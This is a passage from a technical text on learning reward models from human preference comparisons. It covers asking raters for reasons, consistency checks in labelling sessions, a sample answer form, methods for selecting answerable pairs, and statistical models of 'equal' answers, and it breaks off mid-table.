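A designer can also ask raters why they chose a clip. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), people compared pairs of simulated drives and then named the feature most responsible for their preference. A program described each drive by seven features, including speed, distance from other cars and closeness to the centre of the lane, and had to learn how much weight each person gave them.

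A choice tells the program only that the weighted features add up to more for one drive than for the other. The reason tells it which feature contributed most to the difference. For a feature f, write w for its weight and d for the size of the difference between the two drives on that feature. Basu and colleagues assume

P(rater names f) = e^(β × w × d) / (the sum of the same expression over all features)

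where β is larger for raters who identify the deciding feature more reliably. Suppose the two drives differ only in speed, which contributes 1.0 to the difference in value, and in lane position, which contributes 0.4. With β at 2.5, the value in their simulations, the rater names speed 61% of the time, lane position 14% and each of the other five features 5%. If the rater names lane position instead, the program raises its estimate of how much that person cares about it.

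Ten students each answered 20 queries with the extra question and 20 without it, and could skip a query when unsure. The program learned two reward functions for each student, one from each set. The students then compared the driving these produced in ten new traffic situations, and preferred the version learned from answers that included reasons 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on safety, efficiency and whether they would like to ride in the car.

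The comparison held the number of queries constant, but not the time spent answering them. Two questions take longer to answer than one, so a fairer test would have allowed more plain comparisons. The students were also comfortable with the idea of a feature, and the designers had already reduced driving to seven named features, a kind of list that isn't available when a reward model learns from raw video.

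In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues also found that choices were more reliable when people gave a reason afterwards. They estimated how strongly a difference in value affected the choice, and got 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons followed by a reason. For a difference in value of 0.5, this raises the chance of choosing the better drive from 69% to 94%. Asking why may not be the reason for the improvement, because the program chose different pairs for the two methods. With reasons, it favoured drives that differed in very few features, which are easier to compare anyway. The students agreed that asking why helped them to compare, but Dhar's shoppers put off more decisions after rating how each feature affected their choice.

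In simulations, Basu and colleagues let raters answer "I don't know" to the question about features when no feature stood out, and still used their choice between the drives. After 40 queries, the program assigned 80% probability to weightings close to the true one, compared with 60% when raters had to name a feature every time. The simulations used a single set of true weights, but the design is worth copying. A rater can know which clip is better without knowing why, so a form should store the two answers separately.

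### Checks to plant in a session

A labelling session needs some pairs with predictable answers, mixed in with the rest without any marking.

**An obviously better clip.** The last pair in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training and wording experiments always showed one van hitting a sheep and another avoiding it. The researchers discarded everyone who preferred the collision in this or any other pair, along with people who scored badly on a quiz about the game. These two filters removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned about regret. If the training helped people pass, the researchers compared nearly everyone in the regret group with the more attentive half of the control group.

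A single pair with an obvious answer is a weak test, because a rater who answers at random passes half the time. Discarding raters for a single mistake becomes too strict as the number of checks grows. With eight obvious pairs and one mistake allowed, a rater who answers at random passes about 4% of the time, while a careful rater who slips on one pair in twenty passes 94% of the time. Failures show carelessness or a misunderstanding of the task, and a short conversation with the rater usually reveals which. The answer must also be obvious under the written instructions. If raters are told to put stability first, a robot that stands still may be the correct choice over one that walks with a slight wobble.

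Even careful raters may contradict themselves when **a pair is repeated with the sides swapped**. Someone who picks the better clip 76% of the time will give the same verdict on both showings only 64% of the time. A designer should therefore repeat some easy pairs as well as hard ones. Raters who contradict themselves on about half of the easy pairs are guessing. Those who do so much more often are probably favouring one side of the screen, because someone who always presses "left" picks a different clip every time the sides change. Repeating a few pairs without swapping them confirms this, since such a rater will then appear perfectly consistent.

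**Identical clips.** If the form has a no-preference option, a rater who picks a winner between identical clips either didn't look carefully or thinks the designer expects a choice. If the form forces a choice, these pairs reveal only a preference for one side. A rater who guesses fairly will pick the same side at least 15 times out of 20 only 4% of the time, so the designer needs about 20 answers, collected across several sessions, before drawing a conclusion. Identical clips don't show whether the rater uses "equal" properly for clips that look different, such as a robot putting a mug on the left or the right of a shelf. The designer can test this with a few pairs whose differences they are sure don't matter.

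If a session of 200 pairs included 8 obvious pairs, 12 repeats and 5 identical pairs as checks, the checks would take up an eighth of the rater's time. The designer should decide before the session what will count as a failure, because otherwise it is easy to discard raters whose answers are inconvenient.

### A sample answer form

This form is for the two-legged walking robot. Raters answer with the arrow keys, which Christiano and colleagues used to speed up answering, and press a second key after every answer.

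> **The robot should walk to the right without falling.**
>
> Watch both clips to the end. Judge only what you see in them. A robot that stays on its feet is better than one that falls. If both stay up or both fall, use your own judgement about speed and steadiness.
>
> **Which clip is better?**
>
> ← The left clip
>
> → The right clip
>
> ↓ I have no preference
>
> **If you chose a clip, how much better is it?**
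>
> 1 – Clearly better
>
> 2 – Slightly better
>
> **If you have no preference, why not?**
>
> 1 – I can't see any difference.
>
> 2 – I can see differences, but the clips are equally good.
>
> 3 – Each clip is better in a different way, and I can't decide which matters more.
>
> 4 – I couldn't see or follow what happened.

Every route through the form takes two key presses, so a tired rater saves no effort by claiming to have no preference. The instructions contain one yes-or-no rule about falling and leave the trade-off between speed and steadiness to the rater. If the designer has already decided how to weigh the two, saying so in the instructions is more honest and should lead to fewer answers of the third kind.

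The reasons raters give distinguish most causes of a missing preference. The second reason means the clips are equally good, the third means they can't be compared, and the fourth means the pair needs a better camera angle or a longer clip. The first is harder to interpret, because clips that look the same may be equally good or may differ in something the video doesn't show, such as the force at a joint. The designer can check the recorded data for such differences.

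Raters may not use the reasons as intended, so the designer should try the form on about 30 pairs whose difficulty is already known. These could include two robots walking equally well with different strides, a fast but wobbly robot beside a slow and steady one, and a robot partly hidden behind a wall. If raters give the third reason for the hidden robot, the designer should revise the wording before the real session.

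## Choosing pairs that people can answer

An answer form can record why a rater failed to choose, but only after the rater has spent time on the pair. The program that picks the pairs can save that time by predicting which ones people will be able to answer. Many selection rules instead try to pick the pairs that would improve the reward model most, and often select pairs that hardly anyone can judge.

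### Why informative pairs tend to be hard

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. At the start, it treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the user's favourite. If it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a correct answer would rule out half of this range, but the two clips look the same, so the user can only guess.

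A popular rule called volume removal leads to this question. The program keeps a large set of candidate reward functions, each with a plausibility and its own weights on features such as speed and distance from obstacles. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's plausibility by the probability that candidate had assigned to the answer. The total plausibility lost is the volume removed, and the program picks the pair expected to remove the most.

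Write P for the probability of "first is better", averaged over all the candidates. That answer comes with probability P and removes a volume of 1 − P. The answer "second is better" comes with probability 1 − P and removes P. The expected volume removed is therefore

P(1 − P) + (1 − P)P = 2P(1 − P)

which peaks at 0.5 when P is one half.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question made of identical clips always reaches the maximum. Suppose a question shows K clips, and write P₁ to P_K for the average probabilities of choosing each. The expected volume removed is 1 − (P₁² + … + P_K²). The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all 1/K, and it then equals 1/K. No question can score above 1 − 1/K. If the clips are identical, every candidate gives each of them a probability of 1/K, so the question scores exactly that. (The printed proof averages the squares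 where the method squares the averages, but the limit is the same either way.)

An answer about two identical clips halves the plausibility of every candidate. This removes half the volume, but the candidates' relative plausibility stays the same, so the program learns nothing. Volume removal still worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues think this is because the search for the best pair usually got stuck on a reasonably good one before it found the useless optimum.

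Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree has a related weakness. Christiano and colleagues found that this rule did worse than random choice on some tasks. *S-EPOA*, by Mu and colleagues, offers an explanation. It assumes that each model's estimates of the clips' returns are normally distributed around the true returns, with independent errors and the same spread for every clip. Under these assumptions, it shows that the models' predictions of the rater's choice differ more as the two clips' true returns get closer. The proof is approximate because it replaces the logistic curve with a normal one.

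The effect comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is steepest at a return gap of zero, so the same error in a return changes the predicted probability a lot when the gap is small and very little when it is large. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 per clip, the standard deviation of the predicted probability across the models is 0.26 when the true gap is 0, 0.18 when it is 2, and 0.03 when it is 5.

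The assumption of equal errors matters because reward models should make larger errors on behaviour unlike anything in their training data. If the errors for an unfamiliar pair have a standard deviation of 3, a true gap of 2 produces a standard deviation of 0.38 in the predicted preference probabilities, and the rule selects this pair over a familiar tie. Selecting by disagreement therefore yields a mixture of unfamiliar pairs and close ones, and Mu and colleagues' result explains only the close ones.

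### Taking the rater's uncertainty into account

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing pairs by information gain, the expected reduction in the program's uncertainty about the weights. They show that this can be written as a difference:

information gain = (program's uncertainty about the answer) − (rater's own uncertainty, averaged over the candidates)

Both are entropies, measured in bits. If the chance of one answer is p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0 at 100%. The rater's own uncertainty is the entropy that would remain even if the program had the rater's exact weights.

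Two extreme pairs show the difference between the rules. In the coin-flip pair, every candidate gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen. In the sure-answer pair, half the candidates give the first clip a 100% chance and the other half give it 0%. Any rater would therefore answer without hesitation, but the program can't predict which clip the rater would choose.

| Pair | Volume removal | Program's uncertainty | Rater's uncertainty | Information gain |
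|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Sure answer | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Volume removal cannot separate the two, because it only uses the average probability, which is one half in both rows.

Suppose the plate-reaching robot's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the user's favourite speed, and the user follows the Bradley-Terry formula. With clips at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, the returns differ by at most 0.2, so the user picks the better clip at most 55% of the time and the information gain is 0.007 bits. Clips at 2.5 and 7.5 also split the range at 5, but if the user's favourite speed is below 2.5 or above 7.5, the returns differ by 5 and the user picks the better clip 99% of the time. The information gain for this pair is 0.74 bits, about a hundred times as much.

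Information gain depends on the program's model of the rater, which may predict that a pair is easy when people find it hard. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in return between the clips, so it leaves out anything else that makes them hard to compare, such as different camera angles.

It also fails for raters who have no fixed weights. Suppose it is unclear how someone weighs a walking robot's speed against its steadiness. An ideal question pairs a fast, swaying robot with a slow, steady one, because the candidate weightings split evenly over which clip is clearly better. The program treats this as a sure-answer pair, but the clips are incomparable for a rater who considers a range of weightings reasonable. The conflict between speed and steadiness makes the pair look informative and also stops this rater from answering.

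### A test with people

Bıyık and colleagues first tried both rules on simulated raters in four tasks, with 100 randomly drawn sets of weights. In every task, information gain gave more accurate weights after the same number of pairs. The simulated raters also made fewer mistakes with it, especially on early questions. However, these raters answered according to the same formula that the program used to select the pairs, so the test favoured information gain.

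The researchers then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people for a task with a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a wheeled base. To encourage consistent answers, each participant first ranked the features, which were described in plain language. They then answered 30 forced-choice questions in random order, 15 selected by each rule, without knowing which rule had selected each question.

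After each question, participants rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and said whether they could tell the clips apart. In all three tasks, they found the questions selected by information gain easier than those selected by volume removal (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced more pairs that people could not tell apart, and the difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005).

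At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants watched one motion for each rule, optimised for the weights learned through that rule. They judged that the motion from information gain matched their preferences better (p < 0.05).

Few studies of pair selection have tested how easy the pairs are to answer with people who did not know how the pairs had been chosen. One that did compared information gain with volume removal, which is a weak baseline because it gives its top score to identical clips. The test with people did not include randomly chosen pairs, and in the simulations information gain caused only slightly fewer wrong answers than random choice.

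### When to stop asking

Every question takes up the rater's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the information gain of each pair. The program stops when the result is negative for every available pair. For example, it stops if the penalty is 0.1 bits per question and the best remaining pair would yield 0.08 bits. The program only needs to look one question ahead. Earlier answers can't raise the expected information from a later question, so if every single question would yield less than its penalty, any series of questions would yield less than its total penalty.

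The difficult part is deciding how many bits of information a rater's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this value on 100 simulated users and then applied it to 100 others, which a designer can't easily do with people.

The cost can also vary from pair to pair. The simulations used a lower cost for pairs in which one feature differed much more than the rest, since these should be easier to interpret. But the answer to a pair that differs only in speed mainly shows whether the rater likes speed, and little about how much steadiness they would give up for it.

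### Comparing different skills

If an agent has learned only one way of moving, most of its clips look alike, and a selection rule has few distinguishable pairs to choose from. *S-EPOA* (Mu et al.) therefore teaches the agent a variety of behaviours before labelling begins.

1. The agent practises without a task. On each attempt it receives a code, called a skill, and earns reward for reaching states that are typical of that skill but rare overall. One code might produce crawling and another hopping.
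2. A separate network learns to predict the return that the agent would earn with each skill, according to the current reward model.
3. The program draws random pairs of clips from different skills. It notes how far apart the predicted returns are and how much several reward models disagree about the pair, rescales both numbers to between 0 and 1, and computes

   score = (1 + difference in predicted return) × (1 + disagreement)

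4. The rater compares the clips in the highest-scoring pairs. The program refits the reward model, and the agent continues from the skill with the highest predicted return.

A pair with a difference of 1 and no disagreement scores 2, as does a pair with no difference and a disagreement of 1. If both values are 0.7, the pair scores 2.89, so the formula favours pairs that are fairly high on both measures.

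Mu and colleagues tested the method with a scripted teacher that answered at random when the returns of the two full runs differed by less than 30% of the recent average. They counted the share of pairs that this teacher could tell apart:

| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
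| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

The gain is large for the two-legged robots and small for the four-legged ones. S-EPOA was also tested with people, who gave 20 answers in each of three runs. Their answers matched the programmed reward more often on pairs chosen by S-EPOA than on pairs chosen by three other methods.

Part of the benefit comes from variety alone. On the four-legged running task, learning skills beforehand improved the results even when the pairs were chosen by disagreement. S-EPOA also learned faster even when the teacher never made mistakes, so avoiding wrong answers can't be its only advantage.

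The predicted difference in return applies to a whole skill, but the rater sees only a short clip. Two skills with very different returns can look the same for a second and a half. Early in training, the prediction also relies on a reward model trained on few answers, so the selected pairs may differ in ways the rater doesn't care about.

### Learning which clips people can compare

CLARIFY, a later method by Mu and colleagues, works with a fixed set of recordings, so it can't collect more varied behaviour from the agent. It learns from the pairs that raters skip.

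1. The rater compares a random batch of pairs and skips the unclear ones.
2. A neural network learns to place each clip as a point on a map. As described earlier, training moves clips together if a rater skipped the pair, and apart if the rater chose one.
3. The same training considers answered pairs two at a time. It places the two winners close together and the two losers close together, compared with the distance from each winner to the other pair's loser.
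4. The program measures the distance between the clips in every past pair, and works out how often raters answered at each distance.
5. It draws new pairs at random, but keeps a pair more often if raters usually answered at that distance. This is rejection sampling.
6. From the pairs that remain, it shows the rater those on which several reward models disagree most. It then refits the map and the reward model, and repeats the process.

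The third step is included because skips alone produce a poor map. The network can overfit when there are few answers, or place all ambiguous clips on the same spot. Combining answered pairs also gives the network more to learn from, since 100 answered pairs form 4,950 combinations. On sweep-into, a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a target area, agents succeeded 40% of the time with neither kind of map training, 53% with skips alone, 62% with combinations alone and 68% with both.

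Suppose past raters answered 30% of pairs whose clips were close together on the map, 60% of those at a middle distance and 80% of those far apart. CLARIFY's formula averages two weightings, one based on the difference between the shares of clear and ambiguous pairs and the other on their ratio. In this example, it gives the close, middle and distant groups weights of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.71. If the three groups are equally common among the new candidates, the weighting raises the expected share of clear pairs from 57% to 73%, while still drawing a quarter of the pairs from the middle group.

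Most of the tests used a scripted teacher that skipped pairs of clips with similar returns. The table compares CLARIFY with OPRL, which selects pairs by disagreement, and with a plain reward model called MR. Each cell gives the share of pairs that the teacher answered and the performance of the final agent.

| Task | CLARIFY | OPRL | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial (dial-turn) | 76% clear, 77.5% success | 32% clear, 57.3% success | 47% clear, 14.5% success |
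| Hammering a nail | 63% clear, 26.8% success | 13% clear, 14.8% success | 50% clear, 0.1% success |
| Sweep-into | 69% clear, 68.0% success | 26% clear, 61.0% success | 37% clear, 23.3% success |
| Two-legged walking | 47% clear, return of 796 | 16% clear, return of 646 | 36% clear, return of 323 |

CLARIFY did best on all four tasks. OPRL received the fewest answers but trained better agents than MR. In the hammering task, about 130 answers to OPRL's pairs trained a better agent than about 500 answers to MR's. The clarity ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much a reward model learns.

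MR's results on the dial and sweeping tasks are somewhat uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists MR at 57.3% on the dial and 61.0% on sweeping, under what appear to be the same conditions. Those are exactly OPRL's figures, so one of the tables may be mislabelled. The hammering and walking results don't have this problem.

Mu and colleagues also trained walking agents on the answers they gave as raters in the test described earlier, with three runs per method. Agents trained on CLARIFY's pairs earned an average return of 421, against 266 for OPRL's, a difference of about 3.5 times its standard error (roughly p = 0.03). In that test, they had stated a preference on more of CLARIFY's pairs than OPRL's (63% against 53%) and agreed with the programmed reward more often (87% against 67%). Agreement was higher partly because CLARIFY chose easier pairs, so it isn't separate evidence that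 CLARIFY's reward model is better. Agents trained by either method fell far short of the 830 that Mu and colleagues got by training on the programmed reward itself. The raters gave half as many answers as the scripted teacher did, and their instructions did not match the programmed reward.

### Asking which of two pairs is easier

Predicting what a rater will find easy is unnecessary if the rater can simply say so. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, introduce distinguishability queries, which work as follows:

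1. The rater sees two pairs of clips.
2. The rater says which pair is easier to judge.
3. The rater chooses the better clip in that pair and leaves the other pair unanswered.

For example, one pair might show a robot crossing the room and a robot falling over, while the other shows two robots walking at nearly the same speed. The rater calls the first pair easier and picks the robot that stays up. The program learns which of those clips is better, and that they probably differ more in value than the two walking clips do. The close pair therefore helps train the reward model, even though the rater never has to guess which walking robot is better.

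This also gives the program evidence of how strong a preference is, while a plain choice gives little such evidence once the gap between the clips is large. Feng and colleagues report faster learning on simulated tasks, particularly in classical control, a set of simple standard problems. They also say in the plain-language summary of *Comparing Comparisons* that people find their system's questions easier to answer.

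However, the rater has to watch four clips for each question, so a fair comparison with ordinary pairs would hold the rater's time constant. The method also treats ease as a sign of a large difference in value, but a pair can be easy to judge for other reasons. Tversky and Russo's participants found the same difference in area easier to judge when the rectangles had similar shapes. If a rater called a pair easier because its clips were alike in other respects, the program would overestimate the difference in value between them.

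### Newer methods

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trains robots to behave in ways that people can tell apart. Whenever the reward model changes, it trains a new way of walking from scratch and compares it with earlier ones. Other methods adjust the agent a little at a time, which tends to produce similar clips.

DAPPER uses "can't decide" answers to train a discriminator, a second network that predicts whether a rater could choose between two ways of walking. These answers do not affect the reward model. During training, each new policy (the rule by which an agent acts) receives reward for doing what raters like, with a weight of 0.4, and for being easy to compare with earlier policies, with a weight of 0.6.

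Kadokawa and colleagues also use the discriminator to pick which earlier policy to show beside the new one. But with their published formula and settings, the easiest policy to compare is at most 0.1% more likely to appear than the hardest. Unless there is a misprint, the selection has almost no effect, and the benefit must come from training distinct policies.

To set the difficulty of their simulations, the researchers asked five people to compare 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot with a reference video that showed the desired posture. People answered "can't decide" on about 60% of the closest pairs and never on the most different ones. The researchers used these answers to set three thresholds for a simulated rater. With the strictest threshold, methods that compared clips of a single evolving policy failed to learn the posture within 2,000 pairs. DAPPER succeeded, and without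 its reward for clips that are easy to compare, it needed over three times as many pairs. DAPPER also learned faster than the basic single-policy method when the simulated rater could answer every pair, so here too some of the gain comes from variety.

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human rater with a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images. The model compares two still images of a robot arm and abstains when it finds no clear difference. Each question takes about 30 seconds of computing time, so abstentions waste time here as well.

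SPEAR trains a network on past answers and abstentions to predict the chance that a rater will answer, then scores each pair by multiplying that chance by the estimated information gain. A pair with a gain of 0.4 bits and a 90% chance of an answer scores 0.36, so it ranks above a pair with a gain of 0.9 bits and a 20% chance, which scores 0.18. SPEAR then picks a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs, because the top few are often near-copies of one another.

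On a drawer-opening task, Wu and colleagues counted how many questions it took to reach a 30% success rate. SPEAR needed 960, with abstentions on 30% of them, while an earlier method with randomly chosen pairs needed 1,640, with abstentions on 56%. The two methods used similar numbers of actual answers, 676 and 729. At this success rate, SPEAR's advantage therefore came mostly from wasting fewer questions and only slightly from getting more out of each answer.

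### The cost of avoiding close calls

Showing raters only the pairs they are most likely to answer may save time, but it can hurt performance. When Mu and colleagues used CLARIFY's map to choose only the clearest pairs, success fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on dial-turn and from 68.0% to 48.6% on sweep-into. OPRL did better on sweep-into, at 61.0%, even though its teacher skipped about three quarters of its pairs.

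Mu and colleagues think the clearest pairs were too similar to one another. Another possible reason is that the reward model could already predict the answers. If the model gives an answer a 98% chance, training on that answer changes the model very little. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but a designer could do so with a varied set of very clear pairs.

Wu and colleagues compared similar rules, using a simulated stand-in for their vision-language model:

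| Rule for choosing pairs | Success midway through training | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 14% |
| Information only | 3% | 21% |
| Chance of an answer only | 22% | 70% |
| Both | 58% | 81% |

Combining the two criteria again worked best, although the final difference between 70% and 81% is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. Choosing for clarity alone did far better than choosing for information alone, unlike in CLARIFY's sweeping task.

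Differences between the raters may explain this contrast. CLARIFY's scripted teacher either skipped a pair or answered it correctly, so a close pair could use up a question but never add a wrong answer. The vision-language models that Wu and colleagues tested made mistakes. When the two images came from nearly the same moment of a demonstration, the models abstained on 76% of pairs and were right on only 62% of the rest. With raters like these, selecting close pairs also brings in wrong answers.

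The weak result for information alone seems to contradict Bıyık and colleagues, who found that information gain led to easy questions. Their simulated raters followed the program's own model, and their rewards were built from a few known features. Wu and colleagues estimated information gain with a neural network that learned from images, and such a network can misjudge which pairs are close. Predicting abstentions directly from past answers avoids part of this problem.

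A reward model trained only on clear pairs can fail to learn the trade-offs that close calls would reveal. In the walking robot example, suppose a rater gives speed a weight of w and steadiness a weight of 1 − w, and that the rater's w is 0.5. If one robot is better on both criteria, we learn nothing about w from the rater's choice. If one robot is 7 points faster and 3 points less steady, the rater chooses it, so w must be above 0.3. If it is instead 3 points faster and 7 points less steady, the rater rejects it, so w must be below 0.7. Both choices are fairly clear, since the weighted totals differ by 2 points.

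If raters never made mistakes, repeating these two questions would show only that w is between 0.3 and 0.7. The reward model still could not predict whether the rater prefers a robot that is 6 points faster and 5 points less steady. That depends on whether w is above 0.45, and for this rater the choice is close, with a gap of only 0.5.

Mistakes give some information about the size of a gap, but under the Bradley-Terry formula they become rare as the gap grows. The precision of an estimate from a fixed number of answers depends on P(1 − P), where P is the chance of choosing the better clip. This product is 0.25 at a tie, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. Measuring a gap of 4 as precisely as a gap near zero therefore takes about 14 times as many answers. Close pairs take many answers to settle, but they are still a more efficient way to estimate gaps than very clear pairs.

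This matters most late in training, when the agent no longer falls over and further improvement means choosing between behaviours that are all fairly good. A difference too small to notice in one clip can also add up over a run twenty times as long. A reward model that has only learned to distinguish walking from falling can't reliably guide the agent at this stage, and the agent may exploit whatever ranking the model happens to give these behaviours.

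CLARIFY's results hint at such a limit. On sweep-into, success rose from 54% with 100 pairs to 69% with 500, but was still 69% with 2,000. An agent trained on the programmed reward succeeded 79% of the time. The kind of pairs used may explain the remaining gap, but so could the reward model's design or the training algorithm.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) examines the same question for language models. It ranks pairs of written answers by the gap between their scores from a rating model, and treats the pairs with the smallest gaps as the difficult ones. In one of the easiest pairs, an answer explaining that hyenas have no chloroplasts scores 10, while an answer saying they have about 100 gets a far lower score. A model could learn to prefer the correct answer in many such pairs without learning much about how to choose between two correct ones. The rest of the title, "If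 You Train Them Right", implies that the value of small-margin pairs depends on how training uses them.

When people do the labelling, these results favour a mix of easy and close pairs. Early on, when the reward model has learned little, pairs that raters can probably answer are a better use of their time. As the agent improves, the designer can make close pairs a growing share of the questions, show each one to several raters, and use longer clips so that small differences can build up. Raising the share gradually also lets the designer see when raters can no longer answer consistently.

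The designer should also set aside some randomly chosen pairs from the agent's current behaviour for testing only. A reward model that predicts 95% of answers on pairs selected for clarity may do no better than guessing on the rest, and only a test that includes close pairs will show this.

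## Training a reward model on "equal" and "cannot tell" answers

Careful selection of pairs reduces no-preference answers but doesn't eliminate them. The program that fits the reward model can leave these pairs out, split the label equally between the two clips, or use a formula that gives "equal" its own probability. These treatments can produce noticeably different rewards from the same answers.

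### Leaving the pair out

A skipped pair stored with weights of (0, 0) stays in the database but adds nothing to the cross-entropy loss. The program should average the loss over the answered pairs only. If 20 of the 50 pairs in a batch are skipped and the program still divides by 50, each answered pair counts for 40% less than it should.

Developers of language models often drop close pairs too. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the developers of Llama 3, who trained only on pairs in which one response was clearly better. Chen and colleagues consider discarding the other pairs wasteful because raters' judgements are expensive to collect.

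Leaving a pair out assumes that the answer contains no information about the returns. That is reasonable if the robot was hidden behind a wall, but not if the rater watched both clips closely and would be content with either.

### Giving the pair a half label

A half label pulls the two predicted returns together. To see how strongly, write d for the predicted return gap R₁ − R₂, and P for the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the first clip, 1 / (1 + e^−d). The loss for a half label is

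loss = −½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P)

As d increases, ln P changes at a rate of 1 − P and ln(1 − P) at a rate of −P. The slope of the loss is therefore

slope = −½(1 − P) + ½P = P − ½

Training moves the predicted gap d in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model predicts a higher return for the first clip, P is above one half and the slope is positive, so training lowers d towards zero. If it predicts a higher return for the second clip, the slope is negative and training raises d towards zero. The slope is 0.38 when d is 2. When d is zero, the loss is at its lowest and the slope is zero, so the loss no longer changes d.

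A clip's return is the sum of its rewards, so training on an "equal" answer pushes the reward for every moment in the clip in the same direction and with the same strength. The answer doesn't identify which moments the model scored too high or too low, so the model has to learn that from other pairs.

The slope for a half label is the average of the slopes for the two possible choices, which are −0.12 and 0.88 at a gap of 2. So if many raters judge the same pair, the fitted probability of preferring the first clip settles at the share who chose it plus half the share who said "equal".

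Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers weakens this pull when the predicted gap is large. Without the allowance, the slope rises towards 0.5 as the gap grows. With it, the slope peaks at about 0.24 near a gap of 2 and falls to 0.02 at a gap of 6, because under the formula an "equal" answer at that gap is probably random. As a result, "equal" answers do little to correct a reward model that is confidently wrong.

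### A threshold for noticing a difference

In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to raters who cannot perceive small differences. In their model, the rater answers "equal" when the difference falls below a threshold. Thurstone's model had earlier been given a similar threshold, but it uses a normal curve where Rao and Kupper's uses a logistic one. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) credits the normal version to a 1960 paper by Glenn and David.

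Rao and Kupper's formulas have one extra parameter, θ, which is at least 1:

P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + θe^R₂)

P(second preferred) = e^R₂ / (e^R₂ + θe^R₁)

P("equal") = (θ² − 1) × P(first preferred) × P(second preferred)

When θ = 1, "equal" has zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Increasing θ makes "equal" more likely for every pair.

Bıyık and colleagues use a version of this in simulations where raters can answer "About Equal". They take it from a 1977 paper by K. Krishnan on thresholds of indifference, and call its parameter δ the minimum perceivable difference:

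P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − (R₁ − R₂)))

P("about equal") = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(first preferred) × P(second preferred)

Multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by e^R₁ gives e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^δ e^R₂). This is Rao and Kupper's formula with θ = e^δ, and the "equal" formulas match too, since θ² = e^(2δ). The parameter δ is the indifference threshold, measured on the same scale as the returns. When the return gap is exactly δ, the rater picks the better clip half the time.

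Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1. When two clips have the same return, a rater then answers "equal" with probability 0.46 and picks each clip with probability 0.27. When the returns differ by 2, the rater picks the better clip with probability 0.73, picks the worse one with probability 0.05, and answers "equal" with probability 0.22. The rater is therefore only about twice as likely to answer "equal" when the returns are the same as when they differ by 2.

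The training loss is the negative log of the predicted probability of the rater's answer. Choosing one clip counts for more under this loss than under the Bradley-Terry model, because the rater could have said "equal" and didn't. At a predicted gap of 0, the loss for a choice has a slope of magnitude 0.73, compared with 0.5 under Bradley-Terry, so it pushes the gap wider more strongly.

If raters do have such a threshold, half labels make the learned reward gaps too small. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) derives this for raters who follow Rao and Kupper's formula but must choose a clip, and pick at random when they would have said "equal". Half labels have the same effect on average because they split each tie evenly. With δ = 1, a true gap of 0.2 becomes 0.16, a gap of 2 becomes 1.67, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.43.

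The derivation treats each pair separately, but a reward model has to give each clip a single return. Suppose one clip is better than a second by 1, and the second is better than a third by 1. The derivation shrinks each of these gaps to 0.80, which implies a gap of 1.60 between the first and third clips. But when it treats those two clips as a pair, it shrinks their gap from 2 to 1.67. The reward model has to compromise, although the mismatch here is small.

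### Keeping the odds between the clips fixed

Roger Davidson proposed another formula in 1970. He started from Luce's choice axiom, which Rao and Kupper's formula violates. The axiom requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. For example, if a rater without an "equal" button chooses the first clip seven times as often as the second, the ratio should still be seven to one after the designer adds the button.

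Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities (the square root of their product). With a parameter ν that sets how common ties are, the three answers have probabilities in the proportions

first preferred : second preferred : "equal" = e^R₁ : e^R₂ : ν e^((R₁ + R₂)/2)

Each outcome's probability is its term divided by the sum of all three. When ν = 0, there are no ties. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that two items of equal strength tie with probability ν / (2 + ν), and that the Bradley-Terry model exactly describes the answers that remain after ties are set aside.

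With ν set to e − 1, or about 1.72, "equal" has a probability of 0.46 at a gap of 0, as in the Rao-Kupper example. At a gap of 2, the probability is 0.36, compared with 0.22 in the Rao-Kupper example. The table also gives the slope of the loss for an "equal" answer, which measures how strongly the answer pulls the two returns together.

| Predicted gap | "Equal", Rao-Kupper | "Equal", Davidson | Pull, half label | Pull, Rao-Kupper | Pull, Davidson |
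|---|---|---|---|---|---|
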